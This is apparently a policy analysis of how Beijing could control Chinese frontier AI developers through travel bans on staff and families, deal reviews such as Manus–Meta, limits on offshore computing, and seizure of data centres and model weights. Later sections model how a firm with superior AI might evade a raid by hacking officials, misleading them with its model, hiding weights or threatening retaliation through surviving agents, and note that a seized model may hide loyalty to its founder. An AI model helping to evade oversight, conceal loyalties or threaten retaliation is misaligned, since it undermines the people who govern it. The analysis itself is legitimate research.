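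According to HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that as far as he knew this was the first time Beijing had extended such restrictions to relatives. But Bloomberg reported that the families of nuclear scientists and state executives have faced similar limits for years. The change is probably that the limits now also cover families of people in private business.

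There is reasonably good evidence that the list exists. Bloomberg's two reports are consistent with each other, and The Wall Street Journal and The Information had separately described milder versions of the same policy a year earlier. The details are less certain. For instance, it is not publicly known whether border officers would stop a listed person who had a valid passport but no approval. Song and Guan explain that when an employer keeps an official's passport or withholds permission, this is usually an internal matter, and that border officers enforce a ban only when a competent authority has imposed it and notified them. The same distinction would presumably apply to private companies.

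### What the controls achieve

Travel controls preserve the state's other options by keeping people in the country. Officials who suspect a founder can take months to investigate him without the risk that he will leave. Refusing him a trip also does the state much less harm than arresting him would, and the refusal may never become public.

Officials could also learn from a travel request that a founder may be planning to flee, since he would probably want to send his wife and children abroad first. Under the earlier rules, he could have bought their tickets without asking anyone.

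Above all, the family rule makes defiance more expensive. The earlier model put a founder's threshold for defiance at 17.5% when independence is worth 1,000 and the punishment is 200. Suppose 150 of that 200 is what the state could do to his family in China. With the family safely abroad, the punishment falls to 50 and defiance becomes worthwhile at

(10 + 50) / (1,000 + 50) = 0.057, or 5.7%.

For a deputy who values independence at only 100, the threshold falls from 70% to 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that keeping a family in the country could matter about as much as any fine.

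China already uses relatives in this way against its critics. Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China's exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the authorities prevented the human rights lawyer Yu Wensheng, who had finished a prison sentence in April, from leaving the country with his wife and son. The wife of the detained artist Gao Zhen says she cannot leave either, and their seven-year-old son, a foreign national, remains with her in Beijing. Amnesty campaigns against these bans, and its cases involve activists rather than engineers, but they make an implied threat to a founder's family more believable. Also in June, the government published a human rights plan that promised to "prevent and rectify" unlawful restrictions on relatives of people involved in crimes. That promise would do little for the children of an AI executive who had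 committed no crime, because it covers only relatives of people involved in crimes and officials would call the restrictions lawful.

Travel controls can keep an engineer from attending a conference in Vancouver, but they can't make him tell the ministry what he knows. The forms he fills in may show where he wants to go and whom he will meet, but they won't show what his company's unreleased model can do. A firm in Hangzhou can also trade shares, design chips or break into a government network without any of its staff leaving the country. Travel controls would therefore do little against a developer that meant to stay in China and outmatch the state from there.

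Officials also need to know whom to restrict. They can identify Liang or a well-known chief scientist from published papers, but a founder could pass off the engineer who administers the computers as a junior technician. A firm able to break into the immigration authorities' network might also delete a name from the list of people to stop. Holding people's paper passports, the state's oldest method, would be the hardest for such a firm to defeat, because hacking would not get them out of a locked safe.

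### Recruitment and early departure

Controlling the travel of important researchers gives others a reason to leave before the controls apply to them. Bloomberg has warned that engineers with global ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers and that firms may find it harder to recruit and keep staff. The best available figures predate the approval rule, so they can't show how it affected recruitment. According to HK01's summary of an article by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 69% of AI researchers with a first degree from a Chinese university worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. China still had a net outflow of 1,729 top AI researchers in 2025. The article suggests that more graduates stayed because the domestic industry was booming and American visas were harder to get.

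A case at Microsoft suggests that many engineers would stay in China even without travel controls. In 2024 the company offered 1,000 of its top engineers there a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted, according to Reuters reporting relayed by HK01. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay close to their families. A travel rule makes little difference to people like these. The third who accepted are closer to the people Beijing worries about. They had a foreign employer willing to move them and did not need approval to leave.

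Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that Chinese entrepreneurs still relocate, though more discreetly, and that some arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea, giving up state grants to build abroad from the start. American capital is their main reason for leaving, so travel controls are at most a secondary one. The article also describes a Carnegie China study of 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Singapore, with six million people, was the fifth most common place for leading Chinese AI researchers to do postgraduate study, and many stayed to work there. The reported approval list covers established figures, so a student of 22 can still study in Singapore and stay to work.

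Chinese researchers abroad may also hesitate to come back. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* warns ambitious scientists that returning can mean losing the freedom to leave. It also describes how Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020, attracted by a lavishly funded institute. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, says "carrots are more important than sticks" when it comes to keeping talent (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

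Early departures have a mixed effect on the state's control over a leading firm. A researcher who emigrates at 22 will never help a Chinese company outmatch a ministry. But the ministry also needs such researchers to test models and run its own, and it usually pays less than private developers. A talent shortage may therefore affect the state's evaluators before it affects the most successful companies.

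### If AI systems do most of the research

Travel controls suit the AI industry because its most valuable knowledge is in people's heads, and the state can protect that knowledge by stopping a researcher at the border. An analyst at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies called this knowledge "the tacit layer" and said that it stops moving when researchers do, according to *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026).

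If AI agents did most of the research, border checks on people would protect less of the resulting knowledge, because more of it would be in files. An engineer in Hangzhou could send a file the size of Kimi K3, 2.8 terabytes, abroad in a little over six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, without leaving the city.

However, the people who remained would matter more. Today officials may have to watch hundreds of researchers to keep a developer's methods in the country. If five people controlled an automated laboratory, officials could easily keep a close watch on them and their families, provided they had identified the right people. The people instructing the AI agents would usually have relatives whom officials could threaten. The family rule could therefore keep much of its force after the restrictions on ordinary researchers had become almost irrelevant, at least until the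 founder could no longer change what his agents were doing.

Automating research would also give Beijing less reason to hold back from strict travel controls. Officials have to balance their fear of leaks against the industry's need for recruits, whom strict controls could drive abroad. Losing those graduates would do less harm once a developer needed few new researchers. A founder who expected controls to tighten might move his family out while the list of people who need approval to travel was still short.

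## Moving a company, its staff or its computing abroad

A Chinese developer can register its parent company in another country, relocate its staff, or train and run its models on computers abroad. Companies often take one of these steps without the others, and each step exposes them to different governments.

| What the firm moves | What leaves China | What usually stays | Who can act on what has left |
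|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | The shares, and the law that governs shareholders | Subsidiaries, licences, offices, staff | The country of registration, and any country whose investors the firm wants |
| Staff | Skills, daily work, and any code or weights they take along | Relatives, homes, former colleagues | The host government, which grants the visas |
| Computing | Training data and weights | The engineers who log in, and the company that pays | The host government, the data centre's owner, and the United States, which controls chip exports |

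Registering a company abroad is cheaper than moving its staff or computing, but gives it less protection from the state. ByteDance's parent company is in the Cayman Islands, but regulators could still close one of its apps and put a director on the board of a Beijing subsidiary. A foreign parent makes it easier to sell shares to foreign investors, but those shares are worth little if officials stop the Chinese business from operating.

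Moving abroad may not satisfy foreign governments either. Gordon (2026) points out in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that TikTok set up its international headquarters in Singapore and still faced a ban in the United States. The fashion retailer Shein became a Singaporean company to prepare for a New York listing but has not listed anywhere.

### Manus and Meta

Manus moved further than either of them. It makes an AI agent, a program that does research, writes reports or builds websites with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing and released the agent in early 2025. In July 2025 the company announced it had moved to Singapore. It also drastically cut its Chinese workforce and stopped serving users in China, according to media reports that Global Times cites.

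American rules gave Manus good reasons to leave China. Washington largely bars American investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly examining a Manus funding round that included Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Gordon adds that a Singaporean company might have found it easier to get advanced Nvidia chips.

On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus and would shut down Manus's remaining Chinese operations. The companies did not publish the price, which Reuters put at about $2 billion. In January China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and overseas investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). The NDRC and the antitrust regulator also reviewed the deal.

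Meta closed the purchase early in 2026 without waiting for the result, and built Manus's technology into some of its own products. Manus employees joined Meta's AI team, and the Chinese investors Tencent and HongShan (HSG) received their share of the proceeds.

In March the NDRC summoned Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who were based in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on three unnamed people.

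On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks had prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. A person briefed on the thinking behind the order told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to reverse. The person saw the order mainly as a warning against similar deals and a way to build leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

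Meta and Manus nevertheless reversed the acquisition. On 11 August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta, and asked some of them to back up their work because it was going to delete data they had generated since 29 December. On 1 September it announced that it was independent again under its founding team.

It is less clear how the shares changed hands. According to Under30CEO's *AI Agents for Business Get a $500M Vote as Manus Goes Independent* (2026), the original investors bought them back from Meta. Under30CEO is a weak source, but in April the Financial Times had mentioned a sale to former investors as one way to undo the deal.

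On 8 October Butterfly Effect said it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus had reportedly hoped for a valuation of about $4 billion, twice what Meta paid, but has not disclosed the final figure. Investors with strong Chinese ties had replaced an American owner, but there is no sign that Manus had to move back to Beijing.

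### Why the order worked

The buyer was American and the company was Singaporean, but Beijing could reach the founders. Once Xiao and Ji went to the meeting, officials could keep them in China. If they had stayed in Singapore, officials could have questioned former colleagues or pressured relatives, but could not have stopped either man at an airport. The founders may have thought that the meeting was routine, or that refusing to attend would mean never going home.

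Meta already owned Manus, so holding the two founders could not transfer any shares. But it deprived Meta of the people it most needed to run the company, and gave the founders a strong reason to want the deal undone.

Beijing's legal argument was based on where the technology came from. Chinese officials pointed out that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. If engineers had built the product in Beijing, the company might have needed approval to transfer it to Singapore, wherever it was based when Meta bought it. Nearly every Chinese developer that moves abroad would have the same problem, because it did its early work in China.

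Meta also had other business to protect. Facebook is blocked in China, but Chinese exporters advertise on it heavily, and Meta reported about $18 billion in revenue from China in its 2024 annual report. The $2 billion price of Manus was equal to about six weeks of that revenue. There is no public evidence that officials threatened this revenue, and cutting it off would have hurt Chinese exporters as well. But Meta had little reason to take the risk for Manus. A buyer such as OpenAI, which does not offer its services in China, would have had less business at risk.

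Manus is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a frontier developer because it had no leading model of its own. At launch, its agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Gordon suggests that the company may not have been very important strategically, and that Beijing acted because Manus was so openly "Singapore-washing", or moving to Singapore to shed its Chinese identity.

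The order also restored the company's ownership but did not recover everything Meta had gained. Meta's engineers had worked with Manus's staff and technology for months, and they kept what they learned. If Manus had been a frontier developer, Meta could have copied its model weights. Even if Meta had promised to delete them, Beijing would have had no reliable way to check.

### Limits on American money

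Chinese regulators also tried to prevent similar deals. On 24 April, three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other regulators had told several private technology companies to refuse American investment unless the government explicitly approved it. AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* lists Moonshot and StepFun among the companies. Regulators also did not want ByteDance to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the Chinese Embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* describes the Manus purchase as the trigger.

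Published rules followed, and since 1 June they have let Chinese authorities review overseas investments and transfers for national security risks, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). The rules also cover services, such as sending technical experts abroad or running training programmes there. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thinks they are aimed mainly at Chinese companies and investors. If such rules had been in force in 2025, officials might have stopped Manus from relocating its engineers months before Meta made its offer.

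The US Treasury also limits American investment in AI, chips and biotechnology in China and Russia, and it widened those limits in October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). For a start-up like Moonshot, Beijing's approval rule therefore blocks little American investment that Washington would have allowed. The rule probably matters more for ByteDance, whose existing American shareholders may want to sell to other Americans.

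Together, these measures make Chinese developers depend more on domestic investors, many of whom depend on the state. But limits on capital don't constrain a firm that needs no investors, such as DeepSeek before 2026.

### Renting computers in other countries

Chinese developers started using foreign data centres because American rules kept the best chips out of China. A developer can instead rent the chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Its engineers in Hangzhou log in over the internet, copy their data onto the rented machines and start a training run that may last for months. When it finishes, they copy the weights back to China, and they can leave a second copy on the rented machines to serve foreign customers.

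For several years, it looked legal for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, banned sending the chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

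Estimates of how much AI computing power China rents vary. Rented machines supplied about a fifth of its total in November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates a quarter, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Rented machines matter more for leading models because they sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power China can use for the most advanced training, or about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

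Renting computing power abroad makes a developer harder for Beijing to watch. Chinese officials cannot enter a data centre in Malaysia, and a training run there does not appear in Chinese electricity records. They can still question the engineers who log in, or trace the payments. Renting abroad also gives others power over the developer's work. The Malaysian police could seize the machines, the owner could cut off access, and the US government could pressure the owner.

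### The American remote-access rule

On 19 November 2026, BIS began to close off this route with a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

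The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's calculations per second by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 counts for 15,832 units, so the limit comes to

12,000,000 / 15,832 = about 758 H100s.

No leading developer could train its next model on so few chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at best. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of that. The largest Chinese runs so far used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would take

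2 × 10²⁵ / (758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

A developer cannot easily get around the limit by spreading its work across data centres, because BIS counts linked ones together. The rule covers access through intermediaries, and it can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A licence is also needed when someone else uses the machines to train models for Chinese entities, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

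Moving the parent company to Singapore does not solve the problem either. Chip sellers have to find out whether a data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from China. If the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. BIS says it wants to stop companies from escaping its rules "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The check could even raise questions about Manus, given its investors.

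It is uncertain how strictly Washington will apply the rule. ChinaTalk estimates the rule could add about six months to the American lead in AI, but doubts the Commerce Department will enforce it. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS will judge licence applications case by case and has not published its criteria. The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States.

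Its legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate renting. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Restricting remote access will probably slow Chinese developers down, but it may strengthen Beijing's control over them. A developer that can't rent chips in Malaysia has to use chips in China, where officials can watch its electricity use and enter the building. American chip sales to China may also strengthen that control. ChinaTechNews reports that regulators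 in Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers that included Alibaba and Tencent.

### Whether a firm with decisive capability could leave

Manus moved to Singapore without any known interference, and Beijing objected only when Meta bought it. A firm with a large lead could not expect the same freedom. Its founder would probably need approval to travel, and officials could treat a relocation plan as evidence that the firm had something to hide.

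A firm could move abroad more easily before anyone noticed its lead. But if it left early, it would have to build that lead without China's supply of engineers and electricity, and with less access to state money. If it waited until it had the lead, the people who built it would be in Hangzhou or Beijing, as would most of their relatives. If research were automated, only a handful of people would have to leave, but officials could guard so few people more easily.

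If the founder and the weights did get out, the firm would need little computing power to use the model it already had. A model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits on about 20 Nvidia H200s, which have the same rating as H100s under the American rule. The firm could run about 37 copies in a foreign data centre without reaching the limit, and each copy could work on many tasks at once. That might be enough to trade shares or break into networks, but it would not be enough to train a successor, and rivals would catch up.

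To get more chips, the firm would have to convince Washington that nobody in China owned or controlled it. It would lose its Chinese investors and probably its Chinese customers, and Beijing would lose much of its control over the firm. But the firm would depend on the American government, which made Anthropic switch off its two newest models within about seven hours in June 2026. A Chinese founder in the United States would have less political protection than Anthropic, and American officials might want his model weights as much as Beijing did.

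A small country might be a better destination. A firm that could outmatch China's ministries could far more easily outmatch those of a country with a few million people. The host might welcome the investment and soon rely on the firm's advice. This is the strongest argument for leaving, but a weak host could not protect the firm. China could threaten the host's trade, and the United States could refuse it chips. A stronger host could resist both, but it could also control the firm. Like the copper companies Vernon described, the firm would get its best terms before it arrived.

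A founder could also stay in China and hide an encrypted copy of the weights abroad, in case the state seized the originals. But the police could still arrest him and make him hand over the key. The copy would protect the firm only if someone outside China also had the key and was willing to use it while the founder was in custody.

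## Seizing data centres and model weights

If a founder won't cooperate, officials can still send people to switch off the firm's computers or take them away. Their aim might be denial, which means stopping the firm from using its model, or acquisition, which means getting the model to work for the state. Cutting off the electricity can be enough for denial and requires no knowledge of AI. Acquisition requires the weights, the software and chips to run them, and the help of people who understand them.

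Officials who want to stop a firm from using its model have to reach every site where the firm could run it on a useful scale. If they want to acquire the model, they need only one complete copy that they can read, but they have to get to it before anyone deletes it.

| Step | Denial | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the sites | Every site with enough chips to matter | One site that holds the best model |
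| Entering them | Optional, if officials can cut the power from outside | Essential |
| Electricity | Off | On, until experts have examined the machines |
| Network | Off | Off |
| Weights | Lock up or destroy every copy | Keep one readable copy |
| Afterwards | Watch for hidden copies and new chips | Supply chips and software, and get staff to help |

### Legal powers

Chinese intelligence officers can enter a company without a court order. The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) lets intelligence staff with the right documents go into restricted places, question people, and inspect or take files. They can also requisition buildings and communications equipment, but must return them and pay for any losses. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution. According to WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence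 Law*, the law added less than its reputation suggests because the Counterespionage Law already granted similar powers.

The Data Security Law of 2021 fits model weights better because it covers any electronic record of information. It requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data for national security or a criminal case. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, which would be negligible for DeepSeek at its reported valuation of 615.5 billion. These laws allow officers to enter a company's premises, and officers can use force if the company resists.

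The state has wider powers under the National Defense Mobilization Law, which lets it convert civilian resources to military use. A revised version took effect on 1 October 2026 and covers threats to China's "development interests" as well as its sovereignty and security, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *China* explains that mobilisation begins with a decision by the legislature's Standing Committee and an order from the president. Under an April draft hosted by NPC Observer, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission could act immediately against a direct threat and inform the Standing Committee at the same time. Local governments could then requisition facilities, equipment and premises, and the authorities could take control of telecoms, networks and energy. The draft's requisition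 list did not include data or software.

The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) notes that the final law lets the government "expropriate" property, where the old one referred to requisitioning it. The institute takes this to mean wider and more permanent control, possibly without a war, and expects the army to draw on civilian AI companies. But the National Defense Law already allowed the state to expropriate or requisition equipment, premises and other property for mobilisation, as China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) shows. The difference between expropriation and requisition also matters less for a model than for a ship, because officials who copy a file have nothing to return and the firm still has its own copy.

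Against a single defiant firm, officials would probably use the intelligence or police powers, which are quicker and need no public order. The mobilisation law would be more useful afterwards. The April draft lets governments assign citizens to defence work and sets no age limit for specialists, so officials could order a firm's engineers to run its model for the army.

The final law can also be used in peacetime. Companies that research, produce or maintain military equipment must keep the necessary data and software ready, Berliner Zeitung reports. If officials applied this requirement to model weights, they could make a developer with army contracts deposit a copy in advance. They would then have the model if the firm later turned against them, provided the firm had deposited its best one.

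### Finding the machines

A Beijing defence think tank argues that resources are only potentially useful until the state can quickly identify, organise and legally allocate them, according to Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis*. The state has had difficulty tracking civilian resources, according to Thorne's (2024) testimony to a US congressional commission, which calls the mobilisation system a complex bureaucracy. The NDRC has now set up a department to coordinate mobilisation, the South Korean news agency Newspim reports. This could help the state mobilise AI companies' resources, because the NDRC also runs the system for reviewing the energy use of large new projects.

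How easily officials could find a training cluster depends on its size. A server with eight Nvidia H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling is included. Suppose a firm wants to repeat one of the largest Chinese training runs so far in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds). With H100s again running at 40% of their peak speed, it needs

2 × 10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) = about 5,800 chips

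and 8 megawatts of electricity. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier AI suits regulation because it relies on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". He projects that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

| Use | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Running one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 | 20 | 28 kilowatts |
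| Training DeepSeek's V3 in 2024, by the company's account | 2,048 | 3 megawatts |
| Repeating the largest Chinese run so far in 100 days | 5,800 | 8 megawatts |
| Training at the draft export threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| Belfield's projection for a leading run in 2030 | Tens of millions | 5 gigawatts |

Belfield's argument is less convincing for Chinese developers today. Eight megawatts is the demand of a medium-sized factory, though still far more than a firm could draw unnoticed. Chinese rules require an energy review for new projects that use more than about 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what 400 H100s consume. A firm that rents space in an existing data centre may avoid its own review, but the operator still sees how much power it uses.

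A firm could move the hardware but would struggle to use it elsewhere. A few lorries could carry the servers for the 5,800-chip run, which weigh about 94 tonnes. Although twenty chips could run in an ordinary office, the full set would need another building with cooling, fast connections and 8 megawatts of power, and the operators who could offer one would know about the new tenant.

If officials seized everything except 100 hidden chips, the firm could still run five copies of its model, but repeating the training run at the same efficiency would take almost 16 years. Seizure would therefore stop the firm from improving its model even if officials missed a few machines. But five copies of a model that is very good at hacking might be enough for the firm to do serious harm.

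Belfield concedes that his argument would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to train across many small sites. A firm with superior AI might achieve both.

### Doors, power and cables

The state owns most of what a Chinese data centre depends on. State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, both state-owned, deliver most of the country's electricity, and a provincial state company serves western Inner Mongolia, which has many data centres. The state-owned China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom run the main networks and many data centres, so a developer that rents space from one of them has a state-owned landlord. Private operators such as GDS and large companies such as Alibaba run their own sites, with their own guards, but on land that belongs to the state or a village collective.

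Electricity companies can cut off a data centre from outside, but data centres usually have batteries to keep the machines running for a few minutes and diesel generators for longer. China's design standard for the most critical data centres calls for about 12 hours' fuel. After that, generating 8 megawatts would take about 50,000 litres of diesel a day, or two tanker loads, which police at the gate could turn back. Since 2025 the government has also encouraged wind and solar farms to supply large users directly, so officials might have to cut more than one line.

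To acquire the model, officials should cut the network first and leave the power on. A data centre with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send out a file the size of Kimi K3 in under four minutes. Cutting the network would also keep the firm's AI agents from acting outside the building and stop the founder from giving them orders remotely. If officials cut the power too early, they could lose the model, since a firm may store its weights encrypted and decrypt them only while the machines are running.

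Cutting off a firm's data centres takes far fewer people than seizing them. A few grid and telecoms managers in their control rooms could cut power and network connections to a dozen sites, while raiding those sites would take hundreds of officers and specialists who know what to look for. Cutting off a shared building would also disconnect its other tenants, which may include banks and hospitals.

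### Running a seized model

If officials capture the weights and the software that runs them, they can probably get the model working. Chinese district governments already run DeepSeek's published models, and an unreleased model from the same company would probably need similar software. The state could easily find 20 chips to run a model the size of Kimi K3, or thousands if many ministries wanted to use it.

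Improving the captured model is harder because the state needs the training data, the firm's experimental records and researchers willing to interpret them. Without these, the model would soon be out of date.

Officials may also be unable to trust a model they seize, because their tests could miss a secret loyalty to the founder. A ministry could restrict the model to isolated machines, but this would rule out many of its most valuable uses.

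### When the weights are already public

Seizing the weights of a published model gains the state nothing, because it can already download them. Nor would seizure keep the model from the firm, which could download it again and run it on any chips it could find. Officials could still take the firm's clusters, and with them its ability to train the next model.

If officials seized an open-weight developer's models, they would gain only its lead over what it had already published. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, an unreleased model six months ahead could handle hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long as the published one could. That might justify a raid on a firm the state already distrusted, but hardly on a cooperative one. ByteDance keeps its strongest models closed, so the state would gain more from seizing those. The same would be true of other developers if Beijing's planned export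 licences led them to stop publishing their weights.

### A firm that knows the police are coming

A firm with better AI than the security services might learn of a raid in advance by hacking their computers or through a leak. If 200 people knew about the plan and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, there would be an 87% chance of at least one leak. With ten people, the chance would be about 10%. These figures are illustrative, but denial needs fewer people than seizure, so a plan for it would be less likely to leak. Officials could also plan on paper and in person, which would protect them from hackers but make it harder to coordinate a raid in several provinces.

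A firm warned of a seizure could delete its model weights or copy them elsewhere within hours, but it could not move and reconnect thousands of chips that quickly. Superior AI could therefore help a firm keep the state from obtaining its model long before it could help the firm stop the state from cutting off its computing power.

The firm might also prevent the seizure order. Its AI could help it write reassuring reports, predict which arguments would move a minister, or show planners how much output they would lose. An official who used the firm's model to draft an assessment of the firm would be taking advice from the firm itself. But the police, the Ministry of State Security and the Party's discipline inspectors can each act against a company, so the firm would have to mislead all of them, or someone senior enough to overrule them.

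The firm could also threaten to retaliate by attacking banks or the power grid. Switching off its servers would stop the AI agents running on them, so the threat is credible only if some of the firm's agents or malicious software would survive elsewhere. Officials might not know whether any would, and that doubt alone could deter them from a raid.

Suppose the state would lose G by leaving the firm alone and K by seizing it. Seizure also brings a chance r of retaliation that does damage D. Officials do better by acting if

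G > K + rD

or, put another way, if r is less than (G − K) / D. If K = 20, D = 500 and G = 100, they should act as long as the chance of retaliation is below 16%. If the firm becomes more dangerous and G rises to 300, they should act at anything below 56%. These numbers are again illustrative. By threatening the state, the firm also shows how dangerous it is, which raises G and may bring on the raid. A firm that quietly made itself useful would give officials less reason to act.

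To keep police out by force, the firm would need weapons that work without soldiers. Domino Theory reports that China makes about 70% of the world's drones, but companies other than the AI developer make them. The developer would have to buy or build a large stock, or take control of someone else's, without the authorities noticing. Holding one building would not be enough, because the police could surround it and wait for its generators to run out of diesel. To hold out, the firm would need its own power supply and the ability to repair its own machines, which would in effect make it a small industrial state. This is well beyond what a Chinese developer could do now.

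### What would have to be true for seizure to fail

Denial would fail if the firm had enough chips and electricity that officials couldn't find or reach, including abroad, or if it could hold its sites against the army. It would also fail if officials gave the order too late, or never gave it because they feared the consequences or had been misled. A late or missing order is the most plausible of these failures, as it requires no hidden data centre or private army.

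The state could much more easily fail to acquire the capability. The firm could delete its best model before officials reached it, or officials could seize an older one and mistake it for the newest. They might be unable to read the files, or be afraid to use the model if they could. Researchers might refuse to help or do their work badly.

Beijing can therefore be fairly confident of stopping a developer, but much less confident of taking over what it had built. If officials destroyed the country's best model to control it, they would set back China's AI effort in its competition with the United States. A founder who knew this might expect them to hesitate, and would have more reason to keep the model hard to seize.

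### Takeovers in other countries

American proposals for state control of AI usually rely on contracts and access to chips, backed by the possibility of force. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains how the government could do this without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets it control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If it used this power to claim most of the advanced chips, private firms could no longer train frontier models. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

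A separate statute, 10 U.S.C. § 4882, lets the president order supplies from manufacturers, and take possession of some plants that refuse, but only in wartime or when war is imminent. Courts can also reverse a seizure. President Truman took over the country's steel mills in April 1952 during a labour dispute, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. A Chinese founder could not expect a court to reverse a seizure, so Beijing could act with less fear of being overruled. But an American company that expects a court to protect it has less reason to destroy its model before officials arrive.

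Russia is a closer comparison. In 2023 it placed the Russian subsidiaries of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg under "temporary management", as Kwiatkowski notes in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*. Breweries and dairies are much easier to take over than AI developers, because their recipes hardly change and their staff can carry on as before. The Russian cases are therefore better evidence of how readily a state will seize a company than of whether it could run an AI laboratory.

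Belfield would rather persuade companies to join a partnership with the United States and its allies. The partnership would start with a pilot project, increase its funding if the pilot succeeded, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Companies would join because it offered them chips and they could no longer afford frontier training alone. Beijing already influences the supply of chips and electricity, so it could make a similar offer, and researchers would be more likely to cooperate than after a raid.

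Any merger of this kind, forced or voluntary, would leave Beijing with no rival developers to play off against one another, and would make the head of the merged laboratory the person it most needed to control. *AI-enabled coups* advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary, because a single project with no close rivals gives its leaders far more power.

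## How fast a lead could grow and how fast the state reacts

If officials fail to control a dangerous developer, the most likely reason is that they gave the order too late. Whether they would be late depends on how long they take to notice a problem and act, and how far the firm could pull ahead in the meantime.

### How long officials have taken

| Case | What set officials in motion | First effective action | Latest major step |
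|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Jack Ma's speech, 24 October 2020 | Exchange halts the listing after 10 days | Ma gives up control after about 26 months |
| Didi | New York listing, 30 June 2021 | CAC orders the app out of app stores after 4 days | CAC fines the company after 386 days |
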